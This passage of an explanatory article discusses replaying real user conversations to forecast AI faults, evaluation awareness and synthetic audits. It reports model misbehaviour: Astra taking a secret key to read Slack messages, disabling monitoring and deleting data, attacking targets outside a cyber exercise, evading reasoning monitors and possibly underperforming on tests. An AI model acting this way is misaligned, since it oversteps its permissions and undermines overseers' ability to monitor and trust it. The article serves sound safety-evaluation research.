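OpenAI used the method again for the GPT-6 Astra system card, replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's replies and 73 of Sol's. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Few people writing synthetic prompts would think to test for this with a request about notifications.

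The fall in serious flags may overstate the improvement, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and the same system card reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. One category, searching for credentials, became more common. The results also come from comparing two models on the same tasks, not from checking a forecast against real use. OpenAI treats them mainly as evidence about risks within the company, because outside customers use the model differently.

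### Recognising a test and behaving differently

A replayed conversation should also be harder for a model to recognise as a test, because a real person wrote the user's messages. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. A separate copy of the model classified each transcript as coming from a test or from real use. One monitor flagged reasoning in which the model stated that someone was testing its alignment. Another flagged "metagaming", any reasoning about how people or software will grade or oversee the model.

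| Source of transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed traffic | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

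The scheming tests check whether a model will secretly work against the people it serves, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it will cheat to get a better score. Across all the ordinary tests in the study, including two OpenAI tests that the table omits, the detector correctly identified between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests. It seems to have relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Its false alarms in real traffic often involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

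The detector's results show only that a model can recognise a test when asked to look for one. The model may not think about being tested while it works. The detector recognised at least 99.7% of the transcripts from each of the 15 scheming tests, but in eight of those tests GPT-5.2 never mentioned a test of alignment in its reasoning. Almost all of the 26.8% came from one test about sabotaging safety research, which supplied more than half of the transcripts.

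A model can also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. For example, there is little reason to expect it to solve a mathematics problem differently because it recognises an exam. In the scheming and reward-hacking tests, monitors more often judged that such awareness had influenced the model's decisions, but they relied on what the model wrote, which may not reflect the real cause of its behaviour.

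An experiment at Anthropic provides stronger evidence because it directly changed the model's recognition of tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that researchers identified patterns inside the model that became active in suspicious or artificial situations, then suppressed them. Claude then mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

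Anthropic suspects that recognising a test makes the model's ethical principles more prominent, which would be a fairly harmless mechanism. The effect on measurement is the same whatever the mechanism. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude's rates of deception in tests were low partly because the model recognised that it was being tested.

Replays may also be getting easier to recognise. In the GPT-6 Astra replays, the model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so the last comparison isn't exact. OpenAI puts more weight on how well a judge can tell real work from simulated work. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as the judge, mistook Astra's simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, which is somewhat better than guessing.

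When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, close to the original 53%. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, although the models may have recognised some replays without writing it down.

Two outside groups that tested Astra with invented scenarios were more cautious about their own results. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Because these mentions were so frequent and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

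Evaluation awareness can also make a test overstate the danger in real use. In simulated cybersecurity exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly forbade it. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly reaches that conclusion, it would attack less often in real use than these results suggest.

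The trend continued in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) states that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and doubts that monitoring a model's reasoning will remain useful where it matters most.

Mowshowitz also suspects that the model held back on biology tests, deliberately or not, because its scores fell slightly on some of OpenAI's tests while an outside tester found large improvements. Differences between the tests could also explain the gap. The finding about monitoring matters more for deployment simulation, because many of its graders read the model's reasoning to decide whether a false statement was deceptive.

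### Public conversations and a synthetic audit

Outsiders don't have access to OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. They had three GPT-5 models write a new final reply to each conversation, then compared the fault rates with the real ones in ChatGPT. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT traffic. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

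These results are better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. In a companion study of five models and 19 categories, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The method also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use, although users had written the original messages to much older models. An auditor could use such estimates to tell common faults from rare ones, but many of the estimates would be too rough to show whether a fault had become twice as common.

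An outside auditor would also normally lack the model's full reasoning, which OpenAI hides and which the graders used to identify deception. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0 in the companion study, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. Sheahan and Carroll generated the replies with the same safety software as ChatGPT. If an auditor used the API instead, differences between the API and ChatGPT would add to the reported errors.

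WildChat's conversations are mostly short and involve little tool use, and forecasts based on them were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents. The errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 across the misalignment categories, which include all six, and a few estimates close to zero may have inflated it. A second measure, which allows for small counts, also showed significantly worse forecasts for the six categories. They include fabricated facts, concealed uncertainty and lying about tools, so the WildChat forecasts were least accurate for the categories closest to hallucination.

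Sheahan and Carroll also report a result that favours synthetic tests. They sent 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For 11 of the models, they could compare this ranking with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

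A developer who wanted only to rank these models could therefore have used either method. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also holds in extreme situations. Alternatively, Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as hallucination or agreeing to too much, even though its scenarios target deception and resistance to oversight. In that case, the agreement would be weak evidence about the rare, serious faults Petri was designed to find.

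Release date could also contribute to the similar rankings. Both methods showed newer models doing better, and this alone can make two otherwise unrelated tests rank models similarly. Comparing models released at about the same time would help to rule this out.

Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Using the company's older o3 model as the judge barely changed the ranking, but a judge from another developer would have been a better check. They also had to use release dates to infer the names of some models in the Petri results. Most importantly, a correct ranking doesn't show how often each model misbehaves. If Petri found a fault in 10% of its scenarios for one model and 5% for another, users might encounter it in 10 and 5 of every 100,000 replies respectively, or in 1,000 and 500.

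### What a replay leaves out

The 1.3 million conversations come only from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They exclude temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business accounts, the API and Codex. The forecasts may be less accurate for a lawyer who uploads contracts or a company that has built its own assistant on the API.

Old conversations also can't contain requests that only the new model makes possible. If the rail company's new assistant can rebook trains and the old one couldn't, few customers will have asked the old one to do it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results across similar GPT-5 models do not show that the method would still work if a model's abilities changed suddenly.

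OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure faults that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it still uses red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe risks. Weaknesses such as GPT-5.2's failure on questions about a missing image are much easier to find with a targeted test than with a replay.

OpenAI used the same grader before and after release, so the grader's mistakes can go unnoticed. Suppose the new model fabricates facts in 200 of every 100,000 replies, but the grader catches only half of these. The forecast and the measured rate after release will both be 100, giving a perfect error of 1. A close match therefore shows that the replay resembled real use, but not that either rate is correct. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier system cards, but a new model may misbehave in ways that they are less able to recognise.

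OpenAI also chose the categories, made the forecasts and holds the only traffic that can test them. Registering the forecasts publicly makes it harder to change them unnoticed. Williams and colleagues also published their corrections, including one that made their method look worse. An outside auditor with confidential access could go further by labelling a random sample of replies from both the replay and real use without seeing the company's labels.
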